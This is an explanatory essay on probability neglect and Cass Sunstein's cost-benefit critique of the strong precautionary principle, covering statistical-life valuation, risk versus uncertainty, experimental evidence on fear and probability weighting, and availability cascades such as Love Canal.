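# Probability neglect and the cost-benefit critique of worst-case precaution

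## What do precaution and cost-benefit analysis each ask of a decision-maker?

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long used the idea to argue against the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that governments should act against possible harms before science has settled whether they are real. Sunstein and other critics want regulators to weigh the gains and losses of every option, usually through cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of precaution reply that such weighing works badly when the probabilities are unknown and mistakes are irreversible. The dispute grew up around pollution, nuclear power and genetically modified food. It now extends to proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where the feared worst case is human extinction.

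Sunstein knows the subject as a scholar and as an official. According to the White House's *Cass Sunstein*, he clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall and worked as a lawyer in the Department of Justice. He then became a law professor, and was at the University of Chicago in 2003 when he published the article that contains much of his case against the precautionary principle. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs from 2009 to 2012. That office reviews major federal regulations and the cost-benefit analyses behind them. He now teaches at Harvard.

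### Expected value and the price of a small risk

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Cost-benefit analysis applies this to public policy. The analyst estimates the expected gains and losses of each option, puts them on a common scale, usually money, and compares the totals. This is awkward for regulation because many of the gains are prevented deaths, which the analyst also has to express in dollars.

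American agencies value reductions in the risk of death using the "value of a statistical life". The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the term with an example. A policy would cut the risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so that on average one fewer of them will die. If each person would pay $100 for this, the group would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. A regulation that achieves the reduction passes the cost-benefit test if it costs $6 million and fails if it costs $15 million. The $10 million is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

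The evidence for these payments comes largely from labour markets, where more dangerous jobs tend to pay more. Of the 26 studies behind the EPA's standing figure, 21 use data on wages and job risks, and the other five use surveys of what people say they would pay. That figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a method that yields $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The $10 million in the example is a round number and rather low by current standards.

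A policy passes a cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The people who gain could then, in principle, compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, but the test doesn't require them to. The EPA acknowledges that the test leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and treats the analysis as one input among several.

An executive order by President Clinton has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The guidance on how to do this has been less stable. Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the Biden administration finished a revision in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. What agencies count can also change. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would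 stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. An agency that leaves out the main benefit of a rule is no longer making the comparison that Sunstein defends, so the merits of cost-benefit analysis as a method are separate from the merits of what a government currently does under that name.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, which regulators do not always have. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed reserving "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, adapts the distinction to regulation. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and assign each a probability, as with an activity that carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under Knightian uncertainty,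 she can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities. Under ignorance, she does not know what kinds of harm are possible.

Sunstein illustrates uncertainty in this sense with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 could give a number, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on it.

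In intermediate cases, experts may agree only that the chance of a catastrophe lies somewhere between, say, 1% and 10%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. A decision-maker can treat a narrow range more or less as ordinary risk, but a range of 1% to 99% is almost the same as having no probability at all.

The legal texts on precaution mostly refer to a lack of "scientific certainty", which is broader than uncertainty in Knight's sense. Scientists can be uncertain about a hazard and still estimate its probability well. A soundly estimated 10% chance that a chemical damages the liver is risk in Knight's sense, but it falls short of the treaties' "full scientific certainty". Arguments for precaution that apply only when probabilities are unknown therefore cover fewer cases than the wording of the treaties.

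### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle owes much of its appeal to cases in which governments waited for proof that came too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites asbestos, whose link to lung disease was often established too late to prevent severe damage. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 apparently gave the idea its first international recognition. Variants later appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The treaty of the European Community made the principle a basis of environmental policy, and the European Commission formally adopted it in February 2000. The United States never adopted it by name, and one American official,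 John Graham, compared it to a unicorn. But the Clean Air Act takes a precautionary approach by requiring the EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

Many bodies have adopted the precautionary principle partly because it can mean many things. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, noted that it has twenty or more definitions, which are not compatible with one another. The definitions in two texts span most of the range.

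The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Principle 15 does not specify how much a government must do, and its reference to cost-effectiveness allows an economist to object that a particular measure is too expensive.

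The stronger form came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, attended by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. Participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the victims to prove harm afterwards. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the operative sentences do not mention cost. The statement also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". How demanding this is depends on what the proponent has to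 prove, which the statement does not specify. However, it does require people to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", and a defender of Wingspread can fairly point to that clause when critics say the principle leads people to look at one hazard at a time.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein reproduces. An invented case illustrates the differences: a ministry must decide about a new insecticide that kills fever-carrying mosquitoes, but a few animal studies link it to cancer.

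- Non-preclusion: a lack of scientific certainty does not bar regulation of an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm. The ministry may restrict the insecticide on the strength of the animal studies.
- Margin of safety: regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. If the animals fell ill only above a certain dose, the ministry sets its limit well under that dose.
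- Best available technology: an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available controls, unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. The ministry insists on the cleanest spraying equipment there is.
- Prohibitory: an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm may not go ahead at all unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. Nobody sprays until the manufacturer has cleared the insecticide.

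The Rio Declaration states a non-preclusion version of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Statement's reversed burden of proof appears in the technology and prohibitory versions, which Stewart (2002) rejects as "conceptually unsound" in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*. He still wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and what they might learn by gathering more information before a risky activity proceeds. A critic can therefore reject the strong principle without judging every hazard only by adding up its expected costs and benefits.

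Sunstein similarly attacks the view that a government must regulate any activity that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. On his reading, this strong version of the precautionary principle still requires minimal scientific plausibility, since otherwise any crank could trigger it, but past that threshold the presumption favours stringent controls. He regards the weak versions as sensible, even truistic, but still useful, because in a 1998 poll nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its seriousness was certain.

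Some people have clearly held this view. The declaration of a 1990s conference on the European seas held that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee that the principle forbids certain activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The European Commission's 2000 communication, however, asks for proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits, and Sunstein himself calls it "generally quite sensible". His criticism therefore applies to a position that campaigners have defended and to some legal texts, but to rather less of official European policy than the phrase "the precautionary principle" might suggest.

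### One hazard under three rules

The insecticide also shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose spraying would wipe out the fever, which will kill 40 people if the ministry bans the insecticide. Toxicologists put the chance that the insecticide causes cancer at 1%, in which case 1,000 people would die. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 with the insecticide and 40 without it, so expected value favours permission. At $10 million per statistical life, averting 30 expected deaths is worth $300 million, and a cost-benefit analyst would permit the insecticide if spraying cost less than that.

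The strong principle favors a ban because the harm is plausible and the manufacturer cannot show that it is absent. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also favors a ban, because at worst permission leads to 1,000 deaths and a ban leads to 40. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities or the exact numbers of deaths.

The expected-value answer depends on the 1% estimate. The two options break even at 4%, where 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. If the toxicologists could say only that the chance lies between 1% and 3%, the ministry could still permit the insecticide with confidence. A range of 1% to 10% includes the break-even point, so it doesn't determine which option has the better expected value. Maximin would recommend the same ban in all these cases, which is attractive when probabilities are missing but looks more like a defect when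 they are available.

Maximin and the strong principle can also lead to different decisions. Suppose the fever has some small chance of turning into an epidemic that would kill 2,000 people unless the ministry sprays. The worst outcome could now result from the ban, so maximin leads to permission. Under the strong principle, as its supporters would ordinarily apply it to a new chemical, the ban would remain.

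| What the ministry knows | Expected value | Strong principle | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of cancer; fever kills 40 | Permit | Ban | Ban |
| 5% chance of cancer; fever kills 40 | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Cancer possible, no probability known; fever kills 40 | No answer | Ban | Ban |
| 1% chance of cancer; fever kills 40, or 2,000 in an epidemic | Permit | Ban | Permit |

The strong principle leads to the same answer in every row only because the ministry treats the insecticide as the hazard and the fever as part of the background. A ban that results in 40 fever deaths also threatens human health, so an official who applied the principle to the ban would have to reject it too. This is why Sunstein claims that the strong principle is paralysing, because every option, including inaction, carries risk, and a rule against imposing risks therefore forbids them all.

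If Sunstein is right that the strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis, it is puzzling that so many people find it helpful. Part of his explanation is that vivid worst cases lead people to neglect probability, so they focus on one hazard and overlook the risks of guarding against it. He still defends a narrower principle, catastrophic-harm precaution, which calls for special precautions only where the possible harm is catastrophic. Any one of these three claims could be wrong without undermining the others, because the claim about neglect needs experimental evidence, the claim about paralysis depends on what the strong principle says, and the narrower principle needs a defence from decision theory.

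## Do vivid worst cases make people ignore probability?

Sunstein made the psychological part of his case in *Probability Neglect* (2002), a year before his article on the precautionary principle. He argued that people feeling intense emotion "tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". On his account, the same change in probability matters much less to people when the outcome frightens them than when it leaves them unmoved. He thinks hope has the same effect, so lottery players who picture the prize give little thought to odds of 1 in 76 million.

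Sunstein concedes that large differences in probability often change what people do, though far less than standard theory predicts once emotions are engaged. People also attend to probability more when they can see that ignoring it would have a downside. An unpublished study by Matthew Harrington found that frequent travellers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. Sunstein also allows that people may do well to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. His remaining claim is that strong feeling weakens the influence of a known probability, and "neglect" is a rather strong word for that.

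### Neglect, misjudgement and dread

Suppose a woman cancels a flight the week after a crash. If the news coverage has convinced her that one flight in a thousand crashes, she has misjudged the probability, probably because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Her decision would be reasonable if her estimate were right, and better statistics might persuade her to fly. If instead she knows that the chance is one in several million and would have cancelled at either probability, she is neglecting probability, and better statistics would not change her decision.

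She might also accept the statistics, care about them, and still expect to spend five hours in terror. Sunstein mentions people who refuse to fly partly for this reason. She would almost certainly feel that terror however safe the plane was, and an expected-value calculation that included it could well favour the train. Her choice is easy to mistake for neglect, because the terror does not depend on the probability of a crash and so makes her behaviour look insensitive to that probability.

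Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell whether the availability heuristic or probability neglect is driving behaviour, as one of his own examples shows. People will pay more for flight insurance against losses from "terrorism" than for flight insurance against losses from all causes, including terrorism. He infers that the word evokes images that crowd out probability, but it might equally make an attack seem more likely than it is. Experimenters can largely rule out the second explanation by telling people the probability, provided people believe it.

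### Small probabilities without strong feeling

People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when experimenters do nothing to arouse emotion. Howard Kunreuther and his coauthors asked people what they would pay for insurance. Sunstein reports that the average premium did not vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. In a second set of questions, it was much the same across risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each participant saw only one risk, and a number like 1 in 100,000 means little on its own, so most people would register it as "small but not zero" and answer accordingly.

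Showing people several risks together helps them account for probability less than one might expect. In a British study of road injuries, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large. A regulator who used these answers to value one prevented injury would get a figure two and a half times as high from the smaller reduction as from the larger. The finding is awkward for cost-benefit analysts as well as for the public, because the EPA's value of a statistical life draws on a few surveys of willingness to pay.

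People also tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". When offered insurance against unlikely losses, they pay almost nothing if the probability is below some threshold and far more than the expected loss if it is above. In another study, 90% of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%.

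None of this requires fear, so an experiment in which people pay the same to avoid a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of something horrible does not by itself support Sunstein's claim. They might do the same for something dull. To support the claim, the experimenter has to change the probability by the same amount for a frightening outcome and an unfrightening one, and show that people respond less to the change when they are frightened.

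### Shocks, arsenic and outrage

Sunstein regards an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, as the clearest confirmation of probability neglect. They asked some participants to imagine facing a possible electric shock that was short, painful but harmless, and others to imagine facing a possible $20 penalty. They told each participant that the chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, and asked how much he or she would pay to avoid it. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%, which is close to the expected loss. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

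Probability affected the payment for the penalty far more than the payment for the shock. Going from 1% to 99% multiplied the penalty payment by 18, an increase of $17, and the shock payment by 1.4, an increase of $3. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents.

But dread could produce the same medians. Suppose that someone would pay $7 to escape the prospect of a shock, however unlikely, and another $3 to avoid the shock itself. If they multiplied the $3 by the probability of the shock, they would pay $7.03 to avoid a 1% chance and $9.97 to avoid a 99% chance. Some physiological evidence supports this reading. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people waited through a countdown for a possible shock, and their bodily arousal depended on how strong they expected the shock to be but not on how probable it was. People can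 still take account of probability in their decisions when it barely changes their feelings. In a study of risky investments, the stated probabilities affected the prices people would pay but had little effect on how worried they felt.

Sunstein ran an experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Half the groups read a plain question, and the other half also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student saw one version and ticked one of seven sums, from $0 to "$800 or more".

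| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) | Both descriptions: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) | $103.57 ($50) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $220.73 ($100) |
| Both risks | $129.61 ($50) | $188.33 ($100) | $161.45 ($100) |

A tenfold rise in risk increased the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein calls this "highly suggestive" but acknowledges that the difference between the two increases is not statistically significant. The effect of the vivid wording on the overall mean was not significant either. The only clear result is that payments were larger for the larger risk, though only about twice as large for a risk ten times as high.

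Even the suggestion depends on whether the increase is measured in dollars or percentages. In dollars, the mean rose by similar amounts, $123 with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one. Sunstein has a reason to prefer percentages, because under standard theory the payment is roughly proportional to the probability, so a tenfold risk should multiply any payment by about ten. But the dollar figures are also consistent with a gruesome description adding a more or less fixed sum ($62 at the lower risk, $47 at the higher) without changing the response to probability. The answer sheet also favoured his hypothesis, because it left less room for the vivid mean to rise. Students who read the vivid description would pay $133 on average to remove the smaller risk, and ten times that is well above the top box. If the top box counts as $800, their mean could have risen at most sixfold, while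 the plain mean could have risen elevenfold. The medians fit Sunstein's hypothesis better, rising fourfold with the plain description and not at all with the vivid one, but he warns against relying on them because $50 and $100 were the only options between $25 and $200.

Peter Sandman and his colleagues, who study how to communicate risk, found what looks like a much bigger effect. They compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that does not. People responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. When the two hazards posed the same risk, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced that figure only to about 2,000-fold.

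The figure is less informative than it sounds because it equates two effects without showing that either is large. If people hardly distinguish between small probabilities, a 4,000-fold difference may have little effect on them. A sensible person might also care that, unlike radon, nuclear waste was put there by people, and that somebody could be made to remove it. People who distrust the owners of a waste site may not believe the stated risk, in which case they are not neglecting it. Sunstein grants that ordinary people have some legitimate concerns that the statistics leave out, such as whether a risk is fairly distributed, but he doubts that these explain most of their disagreements with experts.

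### The replication that failed

Rottenstreich and Hsee had also tested their idea with pleasant outcomes. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When participants had only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they chose, 70% did. Under the usual theories, cutting the probability of both prizes equally should not change which one people prefer. The reversal suggests that people give a 1% chance more weight when the prize is exciting.

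The original experiment had only 20 people in each condition, so the difference between conditions was just seven people. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated it as part of a project that retested 28 published findings on participants from 36 countries and territories. Among 7,218 people, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original. The minus sign means the difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction. It was small, but statistically significant because the sample was so large.

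This is a clear failure to replicate, and there is no good reason to keep citing the kiss experiment as evidence of probability neglect. It is less direct evidence against the shock experiment, which Klein and colleagues did not repeat. The shock experiment matters more to Sunstein because it is about fear, but nobody else seems to have repeated it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 2* as the only attempt to replicate any part of the 2001 article. The best-known evidence for neglect under fear is therefore a single experiment with imagined shocks, from an article whose other well-known result failed to replicate in a sample 180 times as large.

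### Side effects and matched sums of money

A second line of research provides better evidence, partly because it compares each person's choices with their other choices. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked students in Basel to imagine needing a drug and to say how much extra they would pay for a version without a given side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then made choices between two drugs, each with some probability of a side effect. They also made choices between two gambles, in which the experimenters had replaced each side effect with the amount that student had named for it.

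A student might be willing to pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea. In the medical version, she chooses between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of diarrhoea. In the money version, she chooses between a 15% chance of losing 15 francs and a 10% chance of losing 20. If her prices reflect how much she minds each side effect, she should make the same choice both times.

Students often chose differently when the outcomes were side effects than when they were matched sums of money. In the first study, 40 participants switched options in 46% of the matched pairs. In the second, which used attractive hotel amenities instead of side effects, 80 students switched in 37%. In the third, 96 participants switched in 43%. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students 44 matched pairs each and found that they picked the same option in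 only 54.7% of them, when random choice would give 50%. The odds of choosing the option with the better expected value were about twice as high for money as for side effects.

Pachur's third study also recorded what people looked at. The experimenters hid each outcome and probability behind an on-screen box that participants clicked to open. When money was at stake, participants opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about five and a half times each per problem. For side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Attention did shift away from probabilities, but only modestly, and participants did not literally neglect them, since they still opened the probability boxes.

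### Ignoring probability or distorting it

Someone can be insensitive to probability without ignoring it. Rottenstreich and Hsee did not themselves conclude that frightened people disregard the odds. They proposed that strong feeling exaggerates a distortion that psychologists had already found in choices about money. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people do not multiply the value of an outcome by its probability p but by a decision weight w(p). Suter and colleagues used this formula for the weight:

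w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) governs how strongly the weight responds to changes in probability, and δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve. When both equal 1, the weight is simply the probability. As γ falls, the curve becomes steep near 0 and near 1 and flat in between, so that people make much of the difference between impossible and barely possible but little of the difference between 20% and 60%. For money losses the average values were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72. For side effects they were γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58. These averages imply the following weights:

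| Stated probability | Weight for a money loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 37% | 73% |
| 50% | 63% | 85% |
| 99% | 94% | 96% |

A 1% chance of a side effect thus gets more than half the weight of a certain one. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplies the weight by about six for money but by less than two for side effects, a pattern similar to that in the shock experiment. Part of this difference comes from the higher δ for side effects, which raises their curve. Rottenstreich and Suzanne Shu had predicted such a rise in 2004, reasoning that dread makes a bad prospect worse at every probability.

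In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (Suter, Pachur and colleagues, 2015), 23 people made similar choices in a brain scanner. The curve was again more strongly bent for side effects than for money. Activity in some of the brain regions that were more active during the money choices also tracked the decision weights, which suggests that those regions process probabilities. But inferring a mental process from the location of brain activity is risky, and with 23 participants the scans add little to what the choices showed.

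The rival explanation is that people apply maximin, the rule that would have banned the insecticide whatever its chance of causing cancer. Psychologists call it minimax when the outcomes are losses. In the example of the two drugs, the expected loss is 2.25 francs (15% of 15 francs) for the drug that may cause fever and 2 francs (10% of 20 francs) for the other. Maximin favours the first drug, even though its expected value is worse, because fever is the less bad of the two possible side effects.

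Experimenters need problems on which the explanations lead to different choices to tell them apart. In 40 of their 44 pairs, Suter and colleagues set a milder but more likely side effect against a worse but less likely one. They chose the probabilities in these pairs so that prospect theory would usually favour the worse side effect. They then calculated how well each rule fitted each student's choices.

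Distorting probabilities can still be hard to distinguish from neglecting them. When γ reaches zero, the formula gives every probability between 0 and 1 the same weight, and prospect theory then leads to the same choices as maximin. Prospect theory also has four adjustable parameters, so it can fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers therefore used a standard correction that penalises each rule for every parameter. On their measure of misfit, a coin toss scores 61. Before the correction, prospect theory scored about 25 on average for money and 44 for side effects. The correction adds about 15 points for prospect theory and only about 4 for maximin, which has one parameter. This raises prospect theory's average score for side effects to about 59, barely better than the coin toss's 61.

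In decisions about money, prospect theory described 95% of students best and maximin none. In decisions about side effects, maximin described 31% best and prospect theory 29%, while neither did better than chance for the remaining 40%. Some people do seem to ignore probability when a side effect is at stake, but on this test they are a minority.

Other studies have produced much higher figures, largely because of the decision rules they compared. Pachur and colleagues compared maximin with undistorted expected value. A person who considers probabilities but distorts them fits neither rule well, and may be placed in the maximin group because there is no better match. When Pachur and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the pooled choices of all participants, no model was clearly best for side effects. *Does time pressure alter the affect gap in risky choice?* (Philips, Pachur and colleagues,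 2025) also used expected value as the only alternative to maximin. Its version of maximin picks the option whose worst outcome the participant rated as less upsetting.

| Choices between side effects | Participants | Competing rule | Share who best fitted a rule that ignores probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, first study | 40 | Expected value | 45% |
| Pachur and colleagues, third study | 96 | Expected value | 76% |
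| Philips and colleagues, no time pressure | 73 | Expected value | 62% |
| Philips and colleagues, time pressure | 80 | Expected value | 61% |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects alone | 42 | Prospect theory | 31% |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects with prices | 40 | Prospect theory | 22.5% |

The studies used different problems and different students, so the competing rule may not explain the whole gap between 76% and 31%. Still, anyone who quotes 76% as the share of people who ignore probability should add that participants in that experiment could not be classified as distorting probability.

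Philips and colleagues tested whether people ignore probability because strong feeling uses up mental capacity. If so, hurrying people should make more of them ignore it. But the share who did was almost identical in the hurried and unhurried groups, although the hurried group answered in about three seconds instead of nearly five. The time pressure was mild, since participants were only told to be quick and did not report feeling more stressed. They speculate that people may instead be trying to avoid regret. Age seems to make little difference. In a comparison of 100 adults aged 18 to 29 with 100 aged 65 to 80, both groups made poorer and more cautious choices about side effects than about matched money losses, and to a similar degree.

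### Is emotion the cause?

The matched-pairs research shows that people treat side effects differently from money, but it is less clear that emotion is the reason. Students in the Suter experiment rated how upset they would be on a ten-point scale, and the averages were 6.3 for the side effects and 5.7 for the matching sums of money. This difference in feeling is small compared with the large difference in choice.

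Side effects also differ from sums of money in that they aren't numbers, which makes it harder to take 10% of diarrhoea than 10% of 20 francs. To test whether this mattered, Suter and colleagues showed half the students their own price next to each side effect, and these students chose no differently from the rest. That counts against the objection, though not decisively, since students can see a price and still not use it. The researchers also acknowledge that the prices may be poor measures of how much people mind a week of insomnia.

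The researchers then looked for an effect of feeling within each type of outcome. Students were less sensitive to probability for the more upsetting money losses (γ = 0.23) than for the less upsetting ones (γ = 0.42). But the more upsetting losses were also far larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so their size could explain the result. The comparison among side effects bears more directly on Sunstein's claim, and there γ fell only from 0.29 for the less upsetting ones to 0.22 for the more upsetting ones.

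Thorsten Pachur is an author of all these studies of side effects, and they all use the same method. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable results. The results would be more convincing if a group with different methods, and perhaps a different theory, had also obtained them.

### Imagined and real shocks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined choices. No one in Sunstein's experiment had to pay $800, and the Basel participants didn't take the drugs. People have little reason to do arithmetic about consequences they won't bear. Sunstein expects real markets to reduce probability neglect, because some buyers and workers notice differences in risk and move prices and wages for everyone else. Most of the wage studies used to estimate the value of a statistical life assume something similar.

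At least one study, *A shocking experiment*, used real pain. Over 120 trials, 37 people with electrodes on one foot learned what shocks of different strengths and probabilities felt like. They then made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but likelier one, and received the shocks that resulted. Participants distorted the probabilities, with a median of 0.685 on a scale where 1 means no distortion. Two earlier studies of imagined money losses had found similar values, 0.69 and 0.70.

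On this evidence, people weight the probability of real pain much as other people weight the probability of losing imaginary money, which neither Sunstein nor Rottenstreich and Hsee would predict. But the experiment did not offer the same people gambles for money, the shocks lasted at most a fiftieth of a second, and the lowest probability was 1 in 6. Participants had also had a lot of practice, unlike people worrying about a nuclear accident.

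The evidence supports the modest version of Sunstein's claim reasonably well. People often give less weight to differences in probability when they think about illness than when they think about money, and some appear to give those differences no weight at all. The evidence that fear is responsible is weaker. The case that matters most to regulators is a frightening outcome with a very small probability, and the direct evidence on it is little more than the arsenic experiment, whose key comparison was not statistically significant, and Sandman's work on outrage. An official can't infer from the public's fear alone that people are ignoring the odds. She would have to find out what they believe the odds are, and whether they would ask for anything different if the odds changed.

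## Does probability neglect lead governments to do too much or too little?

Officials often have to respond to public fear. In the summer of 2001, American news organisations covered shark attacks so heavily that a database search for one month found 940 references to them. No reliable evidence showed that attacks had become more common, and *Time*'s cover story put the chance of an attack at about a thirtieth of that of a lightning strike. New regulations still followed. Sunstein sees a similar sequence in much risk regulation, in which a vivid harm gets attention, frightened people ask for protection, and elected officials provide it because voters expect them to.

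Officials also have reasons of their own to act. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe an "action bias", which is especially likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk. A mayor who closes a beach can take credit for a summer without shark attacks, even if none would have happened anyway. If she leaves it open and a shark kills a swimmer, she will struggle to defend herself by saying that an attack was unlikely.

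Zeckhauser and Sunstein also add a little to the limited laboratory evidence for neglect. When they repeated the arsenic experiment at Harvard, a tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment fourfold with the plain description but only 1.2-fold with the vivid one. However, no group had more than 20 students. In a revised version of the shock experiment, people were willing to pay about as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a certain one.

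### How a fear spreads

Public demand is more than the sum of individual reactions, because people influence one another. Kuran and Sunstein (2007, first published in 1999) call this process an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People with little information of their own treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others go along, whatever they privately think, to win approval or avoid censure. The more often people hear a danger mentioned, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems.

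Suppose a woman who lives near a waste site thinks her neighbours are overreacting. At first she meets other sceptics and reads editorials that share her view. Then some sceptics change their minds and others keep quiet to avoid looking callous, so she hears fewer doubts and starts to wonder what she has missed. When she also stops voicing her doubts, the remaining sceptics have less support.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Some are environmental campaigners, but companies do it too, for example by publicising huge damages awards to build support for changes in the law. Cascades can do good by drawing attention to a long-ignored problem, but they are dangerous because they can spread a false belief just as easily.

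A cascade doesn't require probability neglect, since its members may care a great deal about the odds and simply have them wrong.

### Love Canal and Alar

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were built in the area. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and newspapers began to report residents' health fears. The EPA confirmed in early 1978 that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens, but did not consider them a threat.

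Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, went door to door to organise protests. The local health department published figures to reassure residents but did not explain them, and one mother who read them cried, "Am I going to die?" In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents then asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to relocate 239 families.

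In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on a study that had found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone had leaked the study before the EPA's reviewers could check it, and other scientists later discredited it. That month a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and shortly afterwards President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country.

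The first evacuation looks like ordinary caution, since there were carcinogens in people's basements and the studies were unfinished. The second is harder to defend, but the best evidence of overreaction is Congress's later spending. In 1982 the EPA reported on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and found "no evidence of environmental contamination" at Love Canal. Congress still added $6.9 billion to Superfund in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990, on top of the original $1.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein think much of this money would have saved more lives elsewhere, given that poor diet and lack of exercise killed some 300,000 Americans a year.

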